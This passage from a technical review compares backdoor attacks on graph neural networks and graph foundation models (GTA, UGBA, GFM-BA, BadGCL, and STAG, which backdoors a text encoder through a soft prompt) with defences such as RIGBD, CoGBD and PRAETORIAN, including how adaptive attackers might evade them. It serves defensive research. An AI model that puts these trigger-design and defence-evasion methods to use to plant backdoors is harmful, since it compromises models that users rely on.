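Ordinary poisoning did badly in that setting. When Lin and colleagues adapted GTA and UGBA to a frozen encoder, the attacks succeeded only 17% to 29% of the time on Cora and Pubmed. They attribute this to the classifier on top, which has too few trainable parameters, or none, to learn both the clean task and the trigger. GFM-BA avoids this problem because it doesn't require any part of the model to learn the trigger.

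### What fine-tuning erases

The GFM-BA paper also reports results for SAMGPT and MDGPT when the user fine-tunes the encoder. In these tests, an attack counts as successful if it consistently produces the same class, whichever class that is.

| Model and dataset | CrossBA, before | CrossBA, after | GFM-BA, before | GFM-BA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 95.2% | 90.5% | 100% | 98.7% |
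| SAMGPT, Photo | 96.8% | 87.4% | 100% | 96.0% |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 92.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 98.6% |
| MDGPT, Cora | 95.1% | 93.8% | 100% | 99.3% |
| MDGPT, Photo | 82.6% | 78.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| MDGPT, Computers | 82.0% | 79.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Fine-tuning lowered CrossBA's attack success by 3.9 points on average and GFM-BA's by 1.5. CrossBA's results after fine-tuning had standard deviations of 8 to 17 points, so the difference between the two attacks is uncertain. CrossBA's fixed trigger still worked quite well, although the attack's loss doesn't account for fine-tuning. In the ablation, GFM-BA's attack success fell more without $L_{\text{per}}$, so the term has some effect.

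The test was mild because it used only five labelled nodes per class for fine-tuning, or 35 nodes on Cora and 50 on Computers. The paper does not test whether an attacker can still reach a chosen class afterwards. An attacker who queries the model after fine-tuning could adjust to any changes, but one who had already picked a prototype might find that it now leads to a different class.

More clean data can weaken a backdoor much more. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* reports that the GTA attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on average before a defender fine-tuned the backdoored models on PROTEINS, a graph classification dataset.

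| Architecture | Success after fine-tuning on 5% of the data | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.4% | 79.7% | 72.1% | 63.4% |
| Graph attention network | 86.0% | 63.3% | 58.4% | 38.9% |
| GIN | 42.5% | 35.8% | 27.3% | 22.9% |

The paper's abstract says that fine-tuning on 20% of the data brings the attack's success below 25%, but this holds only for GIN. The GCN still put nearly two thirds of the triggered graphs in the attacker's class. GIN also lost the most accuracy when fine-tuned on little data. With 5%, it classified 59.7% of clean graphs correctly, compared with an average of 74.4% for all the models before fine-tuning, so the attack's success may have fallen partly because the model had become worse overall.

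These results seem to conflict with those of Xi and colleagues, where the backdoor survived even after users trained on 40% of the molecules. The experiments used different datasets, and users probably trained the encoder more heavily in one than in the other. In the earlier study, GTA's attacker also used embeddings from the user's own task. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so a single rate of survival under fine-tuning would mean little.

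*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test in continual learning, where a model is trained on a series of tasks with the aim of retaining the earlier ones. The attacker controlled training on the first task only. The model then learned up to 34 further tasks from clean data, each with two new classes.

At the end, GTA and UGBA succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when the model chose among all the classes it had learned, and 47% to 61% of the time when it chose only between the two classes of one task. A model that ignored the trigger and guessed between two classes would reach about 50%, so there is little sign of a backdoor in either result.

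Li and colleagues' attack, BadGCL, uses one trigger for every input and still succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. They optimise the trigger so that the gradient for learning the backdoor points in a similar direction to the gradient for the clean task. For example, if the two gradients are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), a step of size 0.1 directly down the clean gradient also lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.06. Later training that preserves the clean task should therefore preserve the backdoor too. A second term in the objective favours triggers that shift a node's vector in the same way in each round of message passing.

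A fixed trigger can therefore last through long clean training if the attacker optimises it to do so. But the comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of GTA and UGBA. On CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, GTA reduced the model's final accuracy from 78.1% to 16.4%, although the attacker had tampered with only one of 35 tasks. The adapted attacks seem to have disrupted the model's training as a whole, and a model that can no longer recognise most of its classes is unlikely to still respond to a trigger.

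### STAG attacks the link between graphs and text

Some foundation models classify nodes by comparing graphs with language, without a separately trained classifier. In a text-attributed graph, every node has a text, such as a paper's abstract. During training, the model learns to produce similar embeddings for a node's surroundings and its text. It can then classify a new node by finding the class description with the closest embedding, so a user can add a class by writing a sentence.

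STAG, the attack in *Trojaning the Alignment*, targets this training step. The attacker adds trigger nodes and a trigger phrase to a public graph and supplies a tampered text encoder. The victim then trains a graph encoder that the attacker never sees.

A toy example shows why the attack needs both parts. Suppose the target class's text embedding is (1, 0) and a poisoned node's text embedding is (0, 1).

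- If the attacker adds only trigger nodes, the victim's training pairs the triggered graph with (0, 1), so the graph encoder learns to ignore the trigger.
- If the attacker adds only a phrase that moves the text to (1, 0), the graph looks like any clean one, and the encoder has no pattern to associate with the new text.
- If the attacker adds both, the encoder repeatedly sees trigger nodes paired with (1, 0) and learns the association.

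The researchers measured this on Cora with GraphCLIP, one of three victim models, by counting how often a poisoned node's embedding was closer to the target class's text than to its true class's text. This happened 6% of the time with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger, and 97% with both.

The attacker prepares STAG as follows.

1. A generator turns the embedding of a node's text into features and edges for the trigger. The attacker trains it against a surrogate graph encoder, so that triggered nodes move towards the average text embedding of the target class.
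2. A language model writes five short texts in the style of the target class, reusing keywords from the original node. The attacker gives the trigger nodes the text whose embedding is closest to the generated features.
3. The attacker places 20 learned vectors, called a soft prompt, at the start of the text encoder's input. They move texts containing the trigger phrase towards the triggered graphs, while keeping clean texts close to clean graphs.

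For the graph trigger, the attacker measures similarity as the cosine similarity of two embeddings minus the distance between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but their score is $1 - 9 = -8$. The distance term matters because the victim's model may process the embeddings further, and two vectors that differ only in length could then end up far apart.

The researchers also adapted CrossBA, which attacks only the graph side, and PoisonPrompt, which attacks only the text side. On Cora and OGB-arxiv, CrossBA succeeded 25.8% to 42.7% of the time and PoisonPrompt 1.7% to 31.4%. CrossBA's full results are less uniform.

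| Dataset | CrossBA, GraphCLIP | CrossBA, GraphGPT | CrossBA, G2P2 | STAG, GraphCLIP | STAG, GraphGPT | STAG, G2P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.2% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 93.2% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 61.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 100% |
| WikiCS | 76.6% | 34.3% | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OGB-arxiv | 37.3% | 25.8% | 42.7% | 98.6% | 93.6% | 100% |

STAG performed best in every case and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.4 points. But CrossBA reached 76.6% on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, without reducing GraphCLIP's accuracy, so a graph-only attack can work. CrossBA is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its attacker normally sets the graph encoder's weights, and these victims train their own.

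STAG's attacker knows more about the task than GFM-BA's does, because it uses the texts of the target class. The results show that the attack can work on an unknown graph encoder. Because each experiment trains and tests the victim model on the same graph, they don't show whether the backdoor would still work when the model is applied to a new graph with new classes, although the paper cites the reuse of foundation models as a reason for concern. The paper also reports no test of later fine-tuning.

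The poisoning budget is very large: by default, the attacker poisons 40% of the nodes and attaches eight trigger nodes to each. If this means 40% of the training nodes, the attack on OGB-arxiv adds about 325,000 nodes to a graph of 169,343. Dai and colleagues added 480 nodes to the same graph for UGBA. The paper reports that a 10% poisoning rate was enough for high success on Cora and CiteSeer, but on OGB-arxiv that rate would still add about 81,000 nodes.

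The attacker doesn't change any labels, but this restricts the attack less than it would against a supervised model. The victim model learns from pairs of graphs and texts, so the text serves as a label, and the attacker controls how the text encoder represents it.

Some of STAG's success may also come from evasion. The trigger surrounds a node with eight neighbours whose texts describe the target class, which could lead even a clean model to predict that class. The researchers list a 6% rate for a clean baseline in their embedding analysis, but don't say whether its nodes carried the trigger.

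In the ablations, removing the graph-side loss reduced the attack's success most, though removing the text-side loss also had a substantial effect. Two further losses make the trigger harder to notice, one by keeping its features close to the target class's texts and the other by keeping the number of edges per node close to normal. Removing them made little difference without a defence but weakened the attack when a defender filtered the graph.

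To test concealment, the researchers measured the perplexity of the trigger texts, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Clean texts scored 53 and STAG's trigger texts 58, but the trigger texts' score rose to 20,713 without the loss on features. Removing that loss alone should not cause this increase, because the attacker still chooses among fluent texts written by a language model. The ablation most likely removed those texts as well, in which case the triggers are readable more because of the language model than because of the generator's training.

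## Do adaptive triggers survive defences designed against them?

GTA evaded an early defence that searches for a single change effective on every input. Three later defences instead look for a trigger's effect on its target. In their designers' main tests, they reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to less than 4%. Researchers also tested one of the three against a generator retrained against that defence.

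### Searching for a shortcut that all inputs share

Neural Cleanse, originally designed for image classifiers, checks a trained model for backdoors. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest single change that moves inputs from other classes into it. If the trigger is fixed, the attacker's target class should need an unusually small change. An adaptive attack can use a different trigger for each input, so there may be no small change that works across inputs.

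Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs and tried it on GTA and their two optimised fixed triggers. They measured the change a trigger makes as the sum of the absolute differences between the features of its nodes and those of the nodes it replaces, counting the nodes' connections as features. The models used the public encoder pretrained on ChEMBL. Using 100 molecules from each of Toxicant's two classes, they searched for the triggers that led to each class with the smallest change, then compared the sizes of these changes with a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

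Xi and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the attacker's class has the lower costs, as it should in a backdoored model. A small p-value therefore means that the defender sees no sign of the backdoor, while a large one means only that the costs are compatible with a backdoor. This reverses the usual test, in which the null hypothesis is that the model is clean and a small p-value points to a backdoor. The table gives the p-values.

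| Trigger the defender searches for | Clean model | Complete subgraph, shared features | Fixed, edges and features optimised | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all graphs | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Same structure, features set per graph | $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Structure and features set per graph | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

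GTA's p-values are all below 0.001, like the clean model's, so the test missed GTA's backdoor. The fixed triggers' p-values are all above 0.08.

Xi and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse fails because each graph has its own shortcut. This would explain the first row but not the last, where the defender also tailored the trigger to each graph and should have been able to find GTA's shortcuts. Neural Cleanse probably failed there because such a flexible search also finds evasion attacks on a clean model that need only small perturbations. The perturbation needed shrank on every model, including the clean one, as the search became more flexible.

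The experiment covers one dataset with two classes, so the defender has no group of normal classes to compare with a suspicious one. The test also uses the attacker's target class, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Xi and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, in which the defender makes several copies of an input, deletes random nodes and features from each, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. Deleting more made GTA less successful but also made the model less accurate.

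### What every trigger has to do

Triggers with different structures and features still have to move their targets into the same class. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, express this as a condition on the node's vector. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that the trigger causes, $w_t$ the classifier's weights for the target class, and $\bar{w}$ the average of all the classes' weights, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For a small change to make the target class more likely, it must satisfy

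$$(w_t - \bar{w}) \cdot \Delta h > 0$$

Suppose two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gives the second, which is the target, a probability of 0.2. Then $\bar{w}$ is (0.8, 0.2), and subtracting it from the target's weights gives (−0.8, 0.8). A change of (0, 1) satisfies the condition, but (1, 1) does not because it raises both scores equally.

The condition doesn't restrict what a trigger looks like, so a defender who relies on it has to look for nodes whose predictions depend heavily on a few neighbours, or for disturbed neighbourhoods. The three defences below do this on a poisoned training graph for node classification. They don't protect someone who downloads a tampered encoder, as in the Neural Cleanse test.

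### RIGBD drops edges at random

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR 2025, describes RIGBD, a defence from the group that designed UGBA and DPGBA. RIGBD builds on the fact that these attacks usually join a trigger to its target by one edge. Deleting that edge should sharply change the model's prediction for the target, while deleting an ordinary edge usually has much less effect.

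Testing every edge separately is slow, and it fails if two edges connect the trigger to the target, because the trigger still works when only one is gone. RIGBD deletes many edges at once:

1. The defender trains a model on the poisoned graph and records its predictions.
2. The defender deletes each edge with probability 0.5, records the new predictions, and repeats this 20 times from the original graph.
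3. Each labelled node gets a score that adds up how far its 20 new predictions are from the original one.
4. The defender takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the attacker's class.
5. The defender goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above them as poisoned.

A trigger attached by one edge disappears in 10 of the 20 rounds on average. If a trigger is attached by two edges, both disappear in about five rounds, which is still enough to affect the score. On OGB-arxiv, ten rounds took 0.09 seconds, while testing edges one at a time took 42.56 seconds.

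The model ignores each node's own features during this scoring. Otherwise, deleting two of a node's four neighbours would raise the node's own share of the average from a fifth to a third, and predictions for clean nodes would change too.

The defender then trains a new model to learn the labels of clean nodes as usual and to give the attacker's class a low probability on suspected nodes with the trigger still attached. The model therefore learns to treat the trigger as evidence against that class.

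This second step matters because removing triggers from the training data may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN without DPGBA's triggers and then added them at test time, a control missing from DPGBA's original experiments. On Cora, this clean model still put 34.7% of the attacked nodes in the target class, compared with 97.7% for a backdoored model. On OGB-arxiv, the rates were 5.4% and 95.6%. Evasion therefore accounts for some of DPGBA's success on Cora but very little on OGB-arxiv.

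RIGBD's training also compensates for poor detection. With only two rounds and a deletion probability of 0.1, it found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, but DPGBA's success rate still fell to 1.9%. Deleting the same triggers and training normally left the success rate at about 80%.

### CoGBD looks for nodes that don't fit their neighbourhood

Pan and Chen's defence, CoGBD (May 2026), uses feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. Edge pruning instead compares the two nodes joined by each edge. The averages on OGB-arxiv were as follows.

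| Attack | Clean nodes | Poisoned nodes | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

UGBA is the hardest case because it makes triggers resemble their targets. Pan and Chen argue that this may not be enough, since a trigger node's neighbours include other trigger nodes as well as the target. Suppose a trigger node has a similarity of 0.9 to its target and 0.3 to each of two other trigger nodes. Its average similarity to its neighbours is 0.5, and making it identical to the target would raise the average only to 0.53.

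UGBA's penalty covers edges inside the trigger, not just the edge to the target as described in the argument. Its generator therefore controls more of the neighbourhood than the argument implies, which fits the small gap between UGBA's trigger nodes and clean nodes in the table.

Pan and Chen also give a proof that poisoned nodes have lower feature-based homophily on average. But for subgraph triggers, they assume that the attack reduces a node's similarity to its neighbourhood, which is most of what they set out to prove. Their measurements are better evidence, although they don't show how similar the poisoned nodes were to their neighbours before the attack, so some of the gap could come from the attacker's choice of nodes.

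To detect these mismatches, the defender trains an autoencoder to reconstruct each node's features $x$ and its neighbours' combined features $m$. If the reconstructions are $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{m}$, the node's error is

$$e = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|m - \hat{m}\|^2 + \beta\|x - \hat{m}\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part. The last term grows when a node differs from what the network expects its neighbourhood to look like. DPGBA's generator learns to pass the outlier detector DOMINANT, but it doesn't train against this term. Without the term, DPGBA succeeded 79.3% of the time on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.06% against the full defence.

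By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of flagged nodes without labels, which are suspected triggers, and trains the new model to avoid the given labels of the rest, which are suspected targets. On OGB-arxiv, 3% is about 4,100 nodes, but the attack involves only 565 poisoned nodes and 1,695 trigger nodes, so at least 45% of the flagged nodes must be clean. CoGBD therefore weights nodes by how suspicious they are. Without these weights, accuracy under GTA fell from 65.1% to 60.5%.

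The description of CoGBD has two inconsistencies that matter for reimplementing it. The printed formula for suspicion gives the lowest scores to the nodes with the largest errors, but the text describes the reverse. Also, flagging 3% of nodes on Cora would flag at most about 85, but the reported detection rates for DPGBA imply at least 107 correct detections, so that experiment must have flagged a larger share.

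### PRAETORIAN measures influence and correlation

PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (May 2026), combines two scores. The internal-correlation score, from the test described earlier, is high when a node's hidden features are unusually easy to predict. The external-influence score is high when hiding a node's features greatly changes the model's predictions for its neighbours.

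The internal score and CoGBD, which treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious, can both be correct for the same trigger, although they seem to conflict. If hundreds of triggers mismatch their neighbourhoods in the same way, a network trained on the others can easily predict each one despite its poor fit.

The paper justifies using two signals by splitting a trigger's effect into what its nodes do separately and what they add in combination. Suppose two trigger nodes would each raise the target-class score by 1 alone, but together they raise it by 5. Their separate effects account for 2, and the combination adds the other 3. If the total effect is at least 5, one of the two parts must be at least 2.5. An attacker who wants a large total effect can therefore reduce one part but cannot make both negligible.

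This holds for the exact effects, but PRAETORIAN's scores only approximate them. In 40 runs on Cora and Pubmed, the rank correlation with the exact values was 0.66 for the external score and 0.61 for the internal one. A small effect may also be enough to change the predicted class of a target close to the boundary between two classes.

On OGB-arxiv, neither signal was enough by itself. The table shows attack success rates after the defence.

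| Attack | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| DPGBA | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |

The paper argues that internal correlation misses triggers in which a single node acts on the target, citing UGBA on OGB-arxiv as an example. The table shows the opposite for that attack, so this explanation is incomplete.

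To find the poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN combines the scores, passes them along edges to the labelled nodes, and ranks those nodes. It sets the cut-off at the largest gap between consecutive scores in the top 10% of the ranking, and acts only if at least five nodes above the cut-off share a label. It then searches around the suspected targets for trigger nodes and trains a new model not to assign either group to the attacker's class.

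The five-node rule limits false alarms. PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes in the unattacked Cora and Flickr graphs, and an average of 2.2 in Pubmed and 3.2 in OGB-arxiv. But a stricter rule can miss small attacks. Requiring 11 nodes on Cora, where the attacker poisoned only ten, raised the average attack success rate from 0.4% to 46.2%.

Scoring OGB-arxiv takes 26 minutes, whereas UGBA's attacker needs less than a minute to train a generator for it. A faster version of the scoring reduces detection time by 95% by recalculating only the affected part of the graph and skipping unlikely candidates.

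### How well do the three defences work?

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, as reported by the defence's own designers. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time.

| Attack | Dataset | RIGBD | CoGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 0.0% / 83.7% | 0.0% / 83.5% | 0.4% / 76.9% |
| GTA | Pubmed | 0.0% / 84.3% | 0.9% / 85.2% | 0.3% / 83.2% |
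| GTA | Flickr | 0.0% / 44.2% | 0.0% / 45.4% | 0.0% / 43.0% |
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% / 66.5% | 0.0% / 65.1% | 0.0% / 65.7% |
| UGBA | Cora | 0.0% / 84.8% | 0.0% / 84.3% | 0.9% / 81.9% |
| UGBA | Pubmed | 0.0% / 85.1% | 1.1% / 84.3% | 3.7% / 84.5% |
| UGBA | Flickr | 0.0% / 43.7% | 0.0% / 44.4% | 0.0% / 42.9% |
| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% / 65.2% | 2.9% / 65.4% | 0.1% / 65.9% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 0.0% / 85.2% | 0.0% / 84.7% | 0.2% / 81.9% |
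| DPGBA | Pubmed | 0.0% / 84.6% | 0.0% / 85.5% | 2.2% / 84.1% |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 0.0% / 43.8% | 0.0% / 43.2% | 0.0% / 43.6% |
| DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% / 65.2% | 0.1% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 66.1% |

The defences reduce accuracy only slightly. PRAETORIAN's accuracy against GTA on Cora is low mainly because the attack had already reduced the model's accuracy from 83.6% to 75.9%.

The defences train the model not to predict the attacker's class when a trigger is present, which is how the attack success rate can fall below the 34.7% that a clean model gave for DPGBA on Cora. The model may still put attacked nodes in some other wrong class, so a success rate of zero doesn't mean that it classifies them correctly.

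RIGBD did less well when other researchers ran it. The table gives attack success rates from all three papers.

| Attack | Dataset | RIGBD's designers | Pan and Chen | *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 0.0% | 9.7% | 57.7% |
| GTA | Pubmed | 0.0% | 2.3% | 77.9% |
| GTA | Flickr | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| UGBA | Cora | 0.0% | 13.2% | 92.5% |
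| UGBA | Pubmed | 0.0% | 11.8% | 95.5% |
| UGBA | Flickr | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 0.0% | 12.4% | 75.5% |
| DPGBA | Pubmed | 0.0% | 1.6% | 95.9% |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 0.0% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.5% |

The poisoning budget may explain some of the difference. The attacker in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* poisons 10 nodes on Cora and 40 on Pubmed, a quarter of the budget in the other two studies. In that paper, UGBA's success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4% when the budget fell from 40 nodes to 10, but the researchers changed a pruning threshold at the same time. The budget can't explain the difference on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where all three studies poisoned the same number of nodes.

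The paper also suggests that dense triggers keep working after RIGBD deletes some of their edges. In its version of DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, three edges join the trigger to the target, and each round of RIGBD has only a one-in-eight chance of deleting all three. Those low odds should weaken the signal, but over 20 rounds, about 93% of targets would still lose all three edges in at least one round. The cause of the remaining disagreement is unclear, so RIGBD's near-perfect results may depend on details of the attacks.

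### Attackers who know the defence

All the results so far use generators trained without taking these defences into account. An informed attacker could add the signal a defence relies on to the generator's loss, as DPGBA's designers did with an outlier detector. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may circumvent defences designed from observations of existing attacks. Their main experiments on RIGBD don't include a generator retrained against it. In the closest test, DPGBA's triggers were connected to their targets by two edges, and RIGBD still reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

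RIGBD works by deleting trigger edges, so an attack can also escape it by adding no edges. SPEAR does this by changing the target's own features. In Pan and Chen's main tests, SPEAR succeeded between 62% and 100% of the time against RIGBD, and at most 7.3% of the time against CoGBD.

CoGBD's own experiments vary the attack, the poisoning budget, the trigger's size and the victim's architecture, but none retrains a generator to lower CoGBD's reconstruction error. UGBA comes closest to such an attack because its penalty already narrows the gap that CoGBD measures. Against CoGBD, UGBA's success rate was at most 2.9% in the main experiments and at most 6.0% when the budget, trigger size or architecture varied. These low rates are encouraging, but UGBA's penalty was designed to survive edge pruning rather than CoGBD.

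PRAETORIAN has the most direct test, using versions of DPGBA modified for two informed attackers. One attacker knows the defence's architecture and trains the generator against a detector of the same type. The other has a full copy of the defence and selects triggers by how well they work after the defence has run.

| Attacker's knowledge | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defended |
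|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.3% | 3.0% | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| Full copy of the defence | 98.1% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 68.1% |

When the attacker had a full copy, two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped initial detection, but the third still gave a strong signal. PRAETORIAN passes scores along edges, so it then detected most of the nodes it had missed.

This is good evidence that simply retraining DPGBA doesn't defeat PRAETORIAN, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what an informed attacker can do. The attacker with a full copy could have used the same triggers as the one who knew only the architecture, so it should have done at least as well. It did worse, which shows that the search missed better triggers. The triggers the search found also greatly reduced clean accuracy, which a real attacker would want to avoid.

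Other attacks on PRAETORIAN did better. With single-node triggers and no false labels, DPGBA succeeded 18.1% of the time on Cora, down from 53.7% without a defence. PRAETORIAN found only about a quarter of the triggers, so some of that success may come from evading detection. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect, and its success rate fell to 0.4% with 40 poisoned nodes.

The attack that worked best against PRAETORIAN used random triggers with added noise, without a generator. It reached success rates of at least 80% on Cora by inserting many nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* describes these insertions as conspicuous and suggests that simple checks on the number of connections might catch them. But some of the attacks barely reduced clean accuracy, so a defender who checked only accuracy could miss them.
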